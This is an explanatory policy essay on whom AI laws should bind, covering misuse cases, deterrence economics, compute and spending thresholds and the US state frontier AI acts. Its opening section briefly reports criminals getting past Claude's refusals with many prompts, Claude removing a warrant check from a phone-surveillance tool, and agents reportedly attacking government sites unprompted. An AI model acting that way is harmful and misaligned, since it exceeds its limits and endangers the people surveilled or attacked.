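# Who AI rules should bind: companies only, or governments, individuals and non-profits as well

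## Who a rule on dangerous AI can bind

Every law on artificial intelligence (AI) specifies which acts it forbids or requires and which actors it binds. The actors it binds are its personal scope. A government that wants to stop a dangerous use of AI can bind only companies, usually the few that build the most capable models, or it can bind everyone able to do the same harm, including state agencies, armies, universities, charities and individuals.

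The American company Anthropic develops the Claude models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four operations that allow a rough comparison between kinds of actor, because each used Claude to help identify people by their politics. A user who apparently worked for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and had it return each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning. A unit tied to Iranian security agencies analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Staff of an Iranian opposition movement in exile scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of data, much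 of it stolen, where visitors could look up the adherents of a European political movement by name.

A rule that binds only companies would cover S2T but not the other three. None of the four was a registered charity, though a charity could have typed the same prompts. Posing as a charity is also easy. In a separate operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation.

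Cyberattacks come from a similar range of actors. In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had used the company's coding tool against about 30 targets. *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that private criminals later used more than 1,000 prompts to get past Claude's refusals and stole 195 million identities from nine Mexican government systems.

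### Developing, supplying and using a model

A rule can apply to developing, supplying or using an AI model. Developing means training the model, supplying means giving others access to it, whether paid or free, and using means applying it to a task. A person or body that uses a model under its own authority is called a deployer. One company may do all three activities, but there are far more users than developers, because few organisations can train a leading model and anybody with an account can use one.

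A surveillance system in Mali shows why the difference matters. A consultant in Bamako, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to engineer a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work, but the finished platform kept running because it relied on other models installed on the customer's own machines.

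A legal duty on Anthropic as supplier could hardly have achieved more than that ban did. To affect the running system, a rule would have had to bind either the intelligence service as user or whoever developed and released the local models. Such models are often open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them. After release, the developer cannot cut off a user by closing an account.

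Duties on suppliers also depend on the supplier knowing who the customer is. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model, for a month, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

Rules on use have their own weakness, because they assume a user who intended the act. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of at least four incidents in which AI from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without instructions to do so. A law that punishes whoever orders a break-in would not apply to anyone in these cases. A duty to test and contain the agent would at least bind the developer.

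### Five ways out of a rule

An actor can do exactly what a rule forbids and still fall outside it, for example because the rule's definition of "person" excludes that actor. Statutes commonly provide that no person may do something, and whether this binds a police department depends on how "person" is defined. In *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 73.053* (2013), the Texas Legislature defined the word to cover individuals, companies and associations, and expressly excluded any government, agency or instrumentality. In *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 102A.001* (2023), it adopted a definition for another chapter of the same code that includes an "agency or instrumentality". Neither provision is about AI, but they show that a legislature can include or exclude government bodies with a few words. In 2023, members of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly proposed a general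 definition that included governments and their agencies but excluded artificial intelligence itself, so that the human or body behind a system would remain responsible for it.

Size thresholds exempt smaller actors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. Other laws use a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations. Legislators use cost and compute as proxies for how dangerous a model is because both can be measured before training. A developer just under the threshold therefore has no obligations under the rule, however capable its model turns out to be, and the threshold has no bearing on what a user later does.

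A carve-out, by contrast, removes an actor or a purpose from a law that would otherwise apply. Carve-outs usually cover national security and law enforcement. It is hard to say how far one extends, and in particular whether a carve-out meant for government agencies also exempts the private companies that sell to them.

British judges answered that question in a dispute over Clearview AI, an American company that collects images of faces from the public internet and lets clients search them. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, ordered Clearview to change its conduct and fined it about £7.5 million, according to the law firm RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*. A tribunal overturned both the order and the fine in October 2023 because it found that Clearview's clients were foreign police and security bodies,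 whose work fell under an exclusion in the data protection regulation. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's summary, the exclusion protects only functions that states reserve to themselves and does not cover a company that sells to those states.

The same case depended on whether the regulator had jurisdiction. An actor can also escape a good rule if the regulator has no authority over it, typically because the actor is abroad. Clearview and its customers were American, but the judges held that the ICO had jurisdiction because the company's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the United Kingdom. That ruling came more than three years after the fine and settled only whether the regulator could act. Keeling, a lawyer at A&O Shearman, noted that the lower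 tribunal still had to consider the substance of Clearview's appeal. An actor with good lawyers can delay a case by years with a jurisdictional objection, even if the objection fails.

The last exit is sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue or fine a government without its consent. The government still has a duty to follow the rule, but there may be no remedy if it doesn't. An agency may count as a person, exceed every threshold, have no carve-out and answer to a competent regulator, and a claimant may still collect nothing because the legislature never waived immunity. The protection belongs to the state, so Clearview could not acquire it by serving foreign police, as the law firm EM Law (2025) pointed out. A drafter who wants to bind public bodies therefore has to close all five exits, while one concerned with large domestic companies mostly has to decide where to set the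 threshold.

### Three positions

Universal coverage is the position that a rule on a dangerous AI activity should bind every actor able to carry it out. The main argument for it is that the victim suffers the same harm whoever inflicts it. The misuse cases give this some support. Anthropic saw a suspected state-sponsored group run largely autonomous attacks in 2025, and by September 2026 it had found the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated, down to lone individuals. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an operation from its sophistication. Anthropic sees only its own service and chose the cases because they were striking, so they show that all these actors can work this way but give little indication of how often each does. Most private hacking is already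 a crime, so an advocate of universal coverage has to explain what a further rule on AI would add for individuals. The gap in existing law is easier to find for state agencies.

Corporate-focused regulation would bind companies, usually the largest AI developers, and leave other actors to other laws. The main reason is that training the most capable models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. International governance can therefore concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends regulating the firm as a whole, known as entity-based regulation, because any given model soon falls behind the frontier. This approach depends on the number of firms staying small. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns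 that if progress stopped depending on ever larger initial training runs, many more companies would produce frontier models, and a regulator could no longer keep track of them by name.

A middle view is that every actor should have duties, but not the same ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* frames the design problem as deciding which entities must meet which obligations, with burdens in proportion to the risk and to an organisation's resources. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, treats special duties for frontier developers as a complement to rules on particular uses of AI. The advantage of this approach is that each duty falls on someone able to perform it. Developers can test a model before release and suppliers can close accounts, while the user decides whether to wiretap a country. The disadvantage is complexity, since lawyers can dispute every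 boundary between one set of duties and the next.

### When an actor complies

Being bound by a rule is one thing and obeying it another. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the decision to break a law as an ordinary choice between costs and benefits. Let *Y* be the offender's income from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the punishment, converted into money. The expected utility of offending is then

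*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*),

where *U* measures how much the offender values a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, and the offence pays whenever *Y* is larger than *pf*.

With a regulatory rule, the gain from a breach is the cost of compliance that the actor avoids, including any profit it would have had to give up. Call that cost *C*. Write *F* for the penalty the actor actually feels, which may be far below the figure in the statute, and *R* for the expected loss of reputation. A self-interested actor complies when

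*C* < *p* × *F* + *R*.

Much of the disagreement over personal scope is about *F*. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an actor too poor to pay what it owes, and so "judgment-proof", takes too little care. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because no court can collect the remaining $70,000. In Shavell's model, when the law makes people pay for any harm they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and care then rises with wealth. The problem is smaller when the law demands payment only from those who fell below a set standard of care. Meeting the standard then removes the liability altogether, which is worth doing even for some people who could not pay in full.

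The table applies the condition to one rule with one statutory fine. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Rich firm | Person with few assets | Agency whose fine returns to its own treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance (*C*) | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of being caught (*p*) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fine in the statute | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
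| Penalty actually felt (*F*) | $10,000,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss of reputation (*R*) | $500,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| *p* × *F* + *R* | $2,500,000 | $4,000 | $300,000 |
| Outcome | Complies | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

The firm complies, and would keep complying as long as its chance of being caught stayed above 5%. The person has only $20,000 to lose and can act anonymously. Raising the fine to $50 million would not change this person's decision, but raising the chance of being caught above 25% would, because complying would then be cheaper. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan make a related point in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, where they separate the offender who is never caught from the one who cannot pay, two problems that earlier writers had lumped together. Heavier fines can make up for rare detection only up to the amount the offender can pay.

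No chance of detection is high enough to make the agency comply. Becker counted a fine as a transfer, in which the public gains what the offender loses. When a government fines its own agency and then replaces the money, nobody loses anything. The zero in the table is the extreme case, in which the budget is fully refilled. If the legislature refused to refill it, the fine would affect the agency much as it would a firm. With these numbers, the agency would comply once it had to absorb more than 35% of the fine, so budget rules can matter more than the size of the penalty.

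Companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, an AI developer that could pay any fine set by law might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so liability alone may not keep large firms careful.

Shavell's remedies each bear on who a rule should cover. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful the customer is but may backfire if they cannot. They can require participants to hold a minimum level of assets. That keeps out the judgment-proof, but it also excludes some low-asset parties whose activity would be worthwhile, as Shavell later stressed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). In AI, it would probably exclude small university laboratories and charities.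 Legislators can also extend liability to a richer party that has a relationship with the offender. This is the best economic argument for concentrating on AI companies, since the supplier has the money that the hacker lacks. However, Shavell's condition was that the richer party must be able to control what the other does. A supplier has some control over its account holders, little over a thief with a customer's key, and none over someone running a downloaded model.

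The table also omits other penalties that can deter people and firms, including prison and the loss of a licence. A 15-year-old in Japan is accused of using ChatGPT to write software for an attack that deleted more than 46,000 accounts at an animation company, according to International Business Times UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). Few teenagers could pay for that damage, but the charge is criminal, and the threat of custody can deter people who couldn't pay. Custody costs the public far more than a fine, however, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats whether to use fines, prison or both as a basic question. Courts can imprison an agency's officials but not the agency itself. A firm that depends on selling access to a model may fear losing its licence more than any fine.

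Public bodies answer to voters and judges. A minister can lose office over an unlawful surveillance programme, and a court can order an agency to stop, so an agency may still obey a rule even if fines don't affect it. Researchers studying pollution law have measured how well these pressures work. The pressures are weakest when the victims live abroad and can't vote in the country responsible, as with the targets of foreign espionage.

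Loyalty to a mission can make people more or less likely to obey a rule. A civil servant may follow a rule simply because it is the law. For an intelligence officer who believes a warrant requirement will get people killed, the burden of obeying it is far greater than the paperwork. The hacktivist who spent a month attacking political parties had no obvious profit to gain. Becker's model covers such motives with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, but legislators cannot set that variable by statute.

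## The proposal to regulate only the largest AI developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a law on the most capable AI should apply to the organisations that build it, regardless of a particular model's properties or how people use it. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. The contributor list of Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives his current employer as OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would bind.

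Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on preventive rules against dangers that may first appear at the frontier, such as models that deceive their developers or help someone make a biological weapon. They leave aside narrow systems such as facial recognition, note that identity fraud is already illegal, and accept that some new rules on use may be necessary. Under their proposal, a hacker or a small university laboratory would still have to obey the criminal law, but would have no duty to test models, secure them or report on them.

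### The trouble with model thresholds

Their example of a law triggered by a model's properties is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. It originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and legislators later added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. Developers of such models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

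Training compute is easy to measure. After a series of workshops with academics, campaigners and companies, the policy researchers Toner and Fist noted that it also correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. But no research shows that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the number as a rough way to pick out the next generation of models.

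In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they have longer to think about a question. A threshold on training compute does not count the extra computation this takes, called inference compute.

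Even training compute is getting harder to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and a regulator would have to decide whether that computation counts. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the regulator would also have to decide whether to count the lost work. If a model keeps learning after release, a literal reading of the rule would count every later use of it as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case is a model above the threshold that helps design a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Legislators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and the same model would then be subject to obligations in one state and none in the other. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever accounting method kept them under the threshold. Toner and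 Fist compare this with Americans who split large payments to avoid the reports banks must file on transactions above $10,000.

Evidence from 2026 makes the criticism much stronger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure. SB 1047 would have missed all of these models. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction a year earlier: GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, than the model before it, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

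A lower threshold draws the opposite complaint, that it would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He put that threshold about 100 times below the leading models. Sacks and Kaplan may both be right, since companies train models in different ways. If so, no single threshold can separate the leading developers from the rest.

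Another property of the model might work better than compute, but pretraining loss, one recent candidate, has the same fault. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that laboratories pace themselves by this loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan replied that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. According to IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower score (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The proposal was for voluntary pacing, but a law that used loss as its trigger would sort models just as badly.

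Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against a law that applies only to developers whose models have specified dangerous capabilities. Much of the purpose of regulation at this stage, they say, is to find out which capabilities are dangerous, so the law has to apply before that is known. Basing the law on capabilities would also give developers a reason not to test for them, because finding one would make the developer subject to the law.

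A duty tied to the properties of a single model does not cover risks that come from no one model. A company can guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It can also run hundreds of small models together, each under the threshold.

### The trouble with rules on use

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based law is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The requirement would have covered any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as banking, insurance, education and work.

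The definition of a decision was very wide. If a firm advertised a job on social media, the site's algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement, which affects access to employment, so the firm might have had to assess the algorithm before posting. Asking a chatbot to help draft the job description might also have required an assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that rules on use can burden the economy more than rules on developers, because they cover far more people and activities.

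HB 1709 is an easy bill to criticize, since it addressed discrimination and had little to do with catastrophe. A law against using AI to design a pathogen would cover much less conduct and wouldn't affect job advertisements. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about users' abilities is stronger. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users usually can't detect this and may be its first victims, so a rule on use would put the duty on people who have no means of performing it.

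### The billion-dollar trigger

American law already regulates many banks and insurers as organisations, partly because their products change quickly and one bad internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is closer to banking, and they would have the law cover a developer's activities as a whole. They point out that a law requiring a disclosure for each new model would have to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. A covered organisation could instead report at regular intervals on any major capabilities it had discovered, with an extra report before any especially risky decision between those dates.

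The proposal's sample text defines a covered frontier developer as "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models that learn from large and varied data and can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The text is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

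This definition would also cover a charity, a university or a billionaire who personally paid for a laboratory, if they spent enough. It applies mainly to companies because hardly anyone else spends that much.

It is less clear whether the sample text would cover a government laboratory. An agency that spent $2 billion on a general-purpose model would meet the spending threshold, and "entity" is a broad word. But the text doesn't define it, and elsewhere Ball and Ramakrishnan describe their targets as business or corporate entities. A legislature could include or exclude agencies by defining the term, as Texas did in its definitions of "person". Universities and companies run most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories under contract, so the law would also need to say whether the contractor or the department had spent the money.

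Even if "entity" included agencies, the definition would still have two gaps. A public laboratory might get free time on a government supercomputer, which would keep its recorded spending under $1 billion however much compute it used. A military laboratory that built only a narrow model, such as one that designs proteins, would be outside the definition regardless of its spending, because covered research means work on models with general abilities.

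### Why concentrate on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems, so a regulator can keep staff who understand each one. Few officials have the technical skill for this work, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the shortage to last even if money is plentiful. If the same officials also had to cover thousands of smaller developers, nobody would examine the largest ones closely.

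Spending on this scale is also hard to hide, because auditors can check a company's accounts and most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a training run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. The smaller runs that Kaplan disclosed would leave less physical evidence. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 20,000 chips for the same length of time. A company's total yearly spending would still be visible, because it includes experiments and failed runs as well as the training of the final model.

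Large developers can also pay their fines, unlike a hacker with too few assets to pay, but legislators would have to set the fines high enough to deter companies of this size. The hypothetical $10 million fine in the earlier table would be only 1% of the smallest research budget that the trigger covers.

Developers also know things that nobody else can find out, so a duty to disclose those things has to fall on them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that academic and public researchers cannot reproduce the largest models or the way companies train them. By contrast, a regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart.

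The last argument is that rules aimed at large companies don't burden individual users. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* recommends preserving this advantage as the technology changes. To enforce rules on what individuals do with AI on their own machines, a government would need some way to learn what they run, and inspecting a laboratory with a billion-dollar budget raises no comparable problem.

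These are good reasons to put duties on large developers, but most of them are weaker as reasons to exempt everyone else, and weakest as reasons to exempt governments. Few state agencies could train a frontier model, so including them would add little to a regulator's work. An unclassified agency budget is often easier to inspect than a private company's, and an agency has no personal privacy to protect. The arguments from scarce regulators and from privacy do apply to a person running a model at home. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument and still want the law to cover state laboratories.

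American legislators have so far limited frontier AI laws to large developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces in implementing its law.

### Evasion through corporate structure

A developer might divide its research among several legal entities so that none of them spent more than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Courts can hold a company's owners responsible for what it does ("piercing the veil"). Labour law can treat several connected firms as one employer, and under banking rules, regulators check whether firms are under common control. A developer that spent $5 billion a year would need at least five entities, which would presumably share staff, chips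 and models, and somebody would notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

This answer is convincing for a corporate group if the legislature writes it into the law. The sample text contains no rule for adding together the spending of related entities, although Ball and Ramakrishnan refer in their conclusion to related entities that act in concert. Independent organisations are harder to cover. If three companies with separate owners each spent $400 million on a joint model, the project would cost $1.2 billion and none would cross the threshold. Tests of common control might not apply, and the law would need a separate rule for joint projects.

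Some of the disputes about counting compute would recur as disputes about accounting. A developer could book the cost of artificial training data as a product expense, or describe research on a chatbot as customer support. But these disputes only matter for organisations spending close to the $1 billion threshold, since one spending ten times as much would exceed it under any honest accounting. A company that keeps its spending at $950 million could stay exempt for years, and whether this matters depends on what AI it can build for that money.

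### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that the proposal would leave out developers it should cover. Dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build destructive weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that regulating the largest developers would still be necessary, because new kinds of danger would keep appearing at those companies first. This is plausible, but it supports only the duties on large developers and leaves open what to do about anyone else.

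Falling costs can open the gap quickly. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier. If the price of compute stays constant, a capability that costs *K* to train today will cost *K* / 6^*t* after *t* years. The table starts from a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion and takes 10^27 operations.

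| Years later | Cost of the same capability | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10^27 |
| 1 | $167 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $28 million | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | $4.6 million | 4.6 × 10^24 |

After about 15 months, the run falls below both thresholds in SB 1047, $100 million and 10^26 operations. After three years, it costs less than 0.5% of the spending that would trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule. The original developer would probably still be covered, because it would be spending its billion dollars on something newer. A compute threshold can miss even frontier models, as the Claude models show. A spending threshold still covers the leading developers, but it misses those that follow them.

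The sixfold figure does not account for cheaper chips, which would bring the cost down faster. The rate may also have risen, since Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that outside evaluators found Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the table covers only the cost of one successful run. A newcomer must also pay for staff, data and failed attempts, and may not know the methods that made the leaders efficient.

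Small developers may also gain less than the average suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training four times more efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times at 10^20. Someone repeating an old result on a shrinking budget might therefore get less than the full sixfold gain. But even if costs fell only threefold a year, the billion-dollar capability would cost about $37 million after three years.

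### Open-weight models and the actors behind the frontier

Most people who want a capable model will never train one, because they can download an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a common index. Several flagship releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By December 3, its score matched the best proprietary model's score from 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

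Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from Mozilla, the software organisation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones. Followers spend less because they can train on the leaders' outputs and copy methods that already work. All these gaps depend on the measure used, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A similar average score also doesn't prove that an open model is equally good at a particular dangerous task.

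A regulator who relies on supervising the leading developers may therefore have only a few months before a similar general capability is available to anyone with suitable hardware. Capabilities spread this way much faster than training costs fall, so the decision to release a model matters more than the price of copying one. A spending trigger would still help where the developer is large and within the law's jurisdiction. Amazon would almost certainly cross the $1 billion threshold, so a law could require it to test Ergo before publishing the weights. The law would have little power over a Chinese developer with no business in the country, and none over a person who had already downloaded the model.

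Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier. A second set of duties for somewhat smaller companies might work while only a manageable number of firms could build such systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Governments could restrict the use or even the possession of powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt it would succeed without close cooperation between countries. Any treaty that limits private computing faces the same difficulty. They have more confidence in large public investment to make critical infrastructure resistant to attack, which helps no matter who the attacker is.

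*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, takes the concern about liberty further. It treats restrictions on open models as a greater danger at present than the models themselves, partly because open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. This argument is strongest against a ban on possessing models. It is much weaker against requiring a large company to test a model before release, because the public could still run whatever the company then published.

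Hadfield describes an intermediate approach that would bind commercial buyers as well as developers. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that someone may legally work. Foreign developers would therefore have to register to sell to businesses in the country, and the government could quickly stop commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model that it runs only internally. The penalties would not apply to a private person with a downloaded copy.

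## American frontier AI laws and the universities, non-profits and agencies they leave out

The three American states with frontier AI laws put duties on developers, not on the businesses that buy their models. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which also notes that neither of the other two states requires outside audits.

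Legislators in New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. The three texts differ mainly on agencies, universities, audits and fines (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
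| Frontier developer | A person who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million last year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Definition of "person" | None | Nongovernmental only | Nongovernmental only |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at accredited New York institutions | None |
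| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the acts define as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

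A large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. In Illinois, the duty to have a plan starts only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of supervision.

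Developers write their own plans, and no state sets a minimum standard for them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risk. An exemption from these acts therefore frees a university or an agency from little more than publishing and reporting.

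The main fines apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue has to report the theft of a model if the theft leads to death or injury, but these acts don't fine it for failing to do so. In the earlier condition for compliance, *F* is then zero, and reputation is the only incentive left to report. California lets employees who assess these risks sue a developer of any size for retaliating against them. Even for a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, so it would have little effect on a company that expected to commit one violation.

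### What "person" means in each state

New York and Illinois define "person" with a list that starts with individuals and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too, so neither act would cover a state agency that trained a model, though both would cover a charity. None of the three states mentions profit or tax status in its definition of a developer.

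The closing words about people acting in concert may also fill a gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text. If three independent companies trained a model together, New York or Illinois could argue that the group was the developer. It is less clear whether the state could then add up the companies' revenues, because the acts combine revenue only for affiliates (bodies under common control).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains no wording that limits it to nongovernmental bodies, and it does not define "person". This leaves open whether the act binds California's own agencies, because the state's courts presume that general words in a statute do not bind public bodies if that would interfere with their sovereign powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons"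 under the state's law on false claims, but that the operators of charter schools were. A court could similarly find that SB 53 does not bind a state agency with a frontier model.

All three acts also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion helps companies as well as agencies. If a federal agency lawfully used a company's model in an operation that killed 60 people, the company would not have to plan for that risk. The British judges in the Clearview case refused to let a private supplier share its customers' exemption, but the American exclusion takes the risk out of the definition for everyone, including suppliers. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

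### Four hypothetical developers

Suppose four organisations have each trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offer it to outside users in all three states. The first is a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. The second is a charity that takes in $50 million a year and spends $1 billion a year from an old gift. The third is a non-profit corporation that has an income of $200 million and is governed equally by ten private universities. The fourth is a national laboratory that a contractor runs for the Energy Department.

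| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | All duties, with fines | All duties, with fines | All duties, with fines |
| Charity | Basic duties, no fines | Basic duties, no fines | Basic duties, no fines |
| University consortium | Basic duties, no fines | Basic duties, no fines, unless a court extends the university exemption | Basic duties, no fines |
| National laboratory | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |

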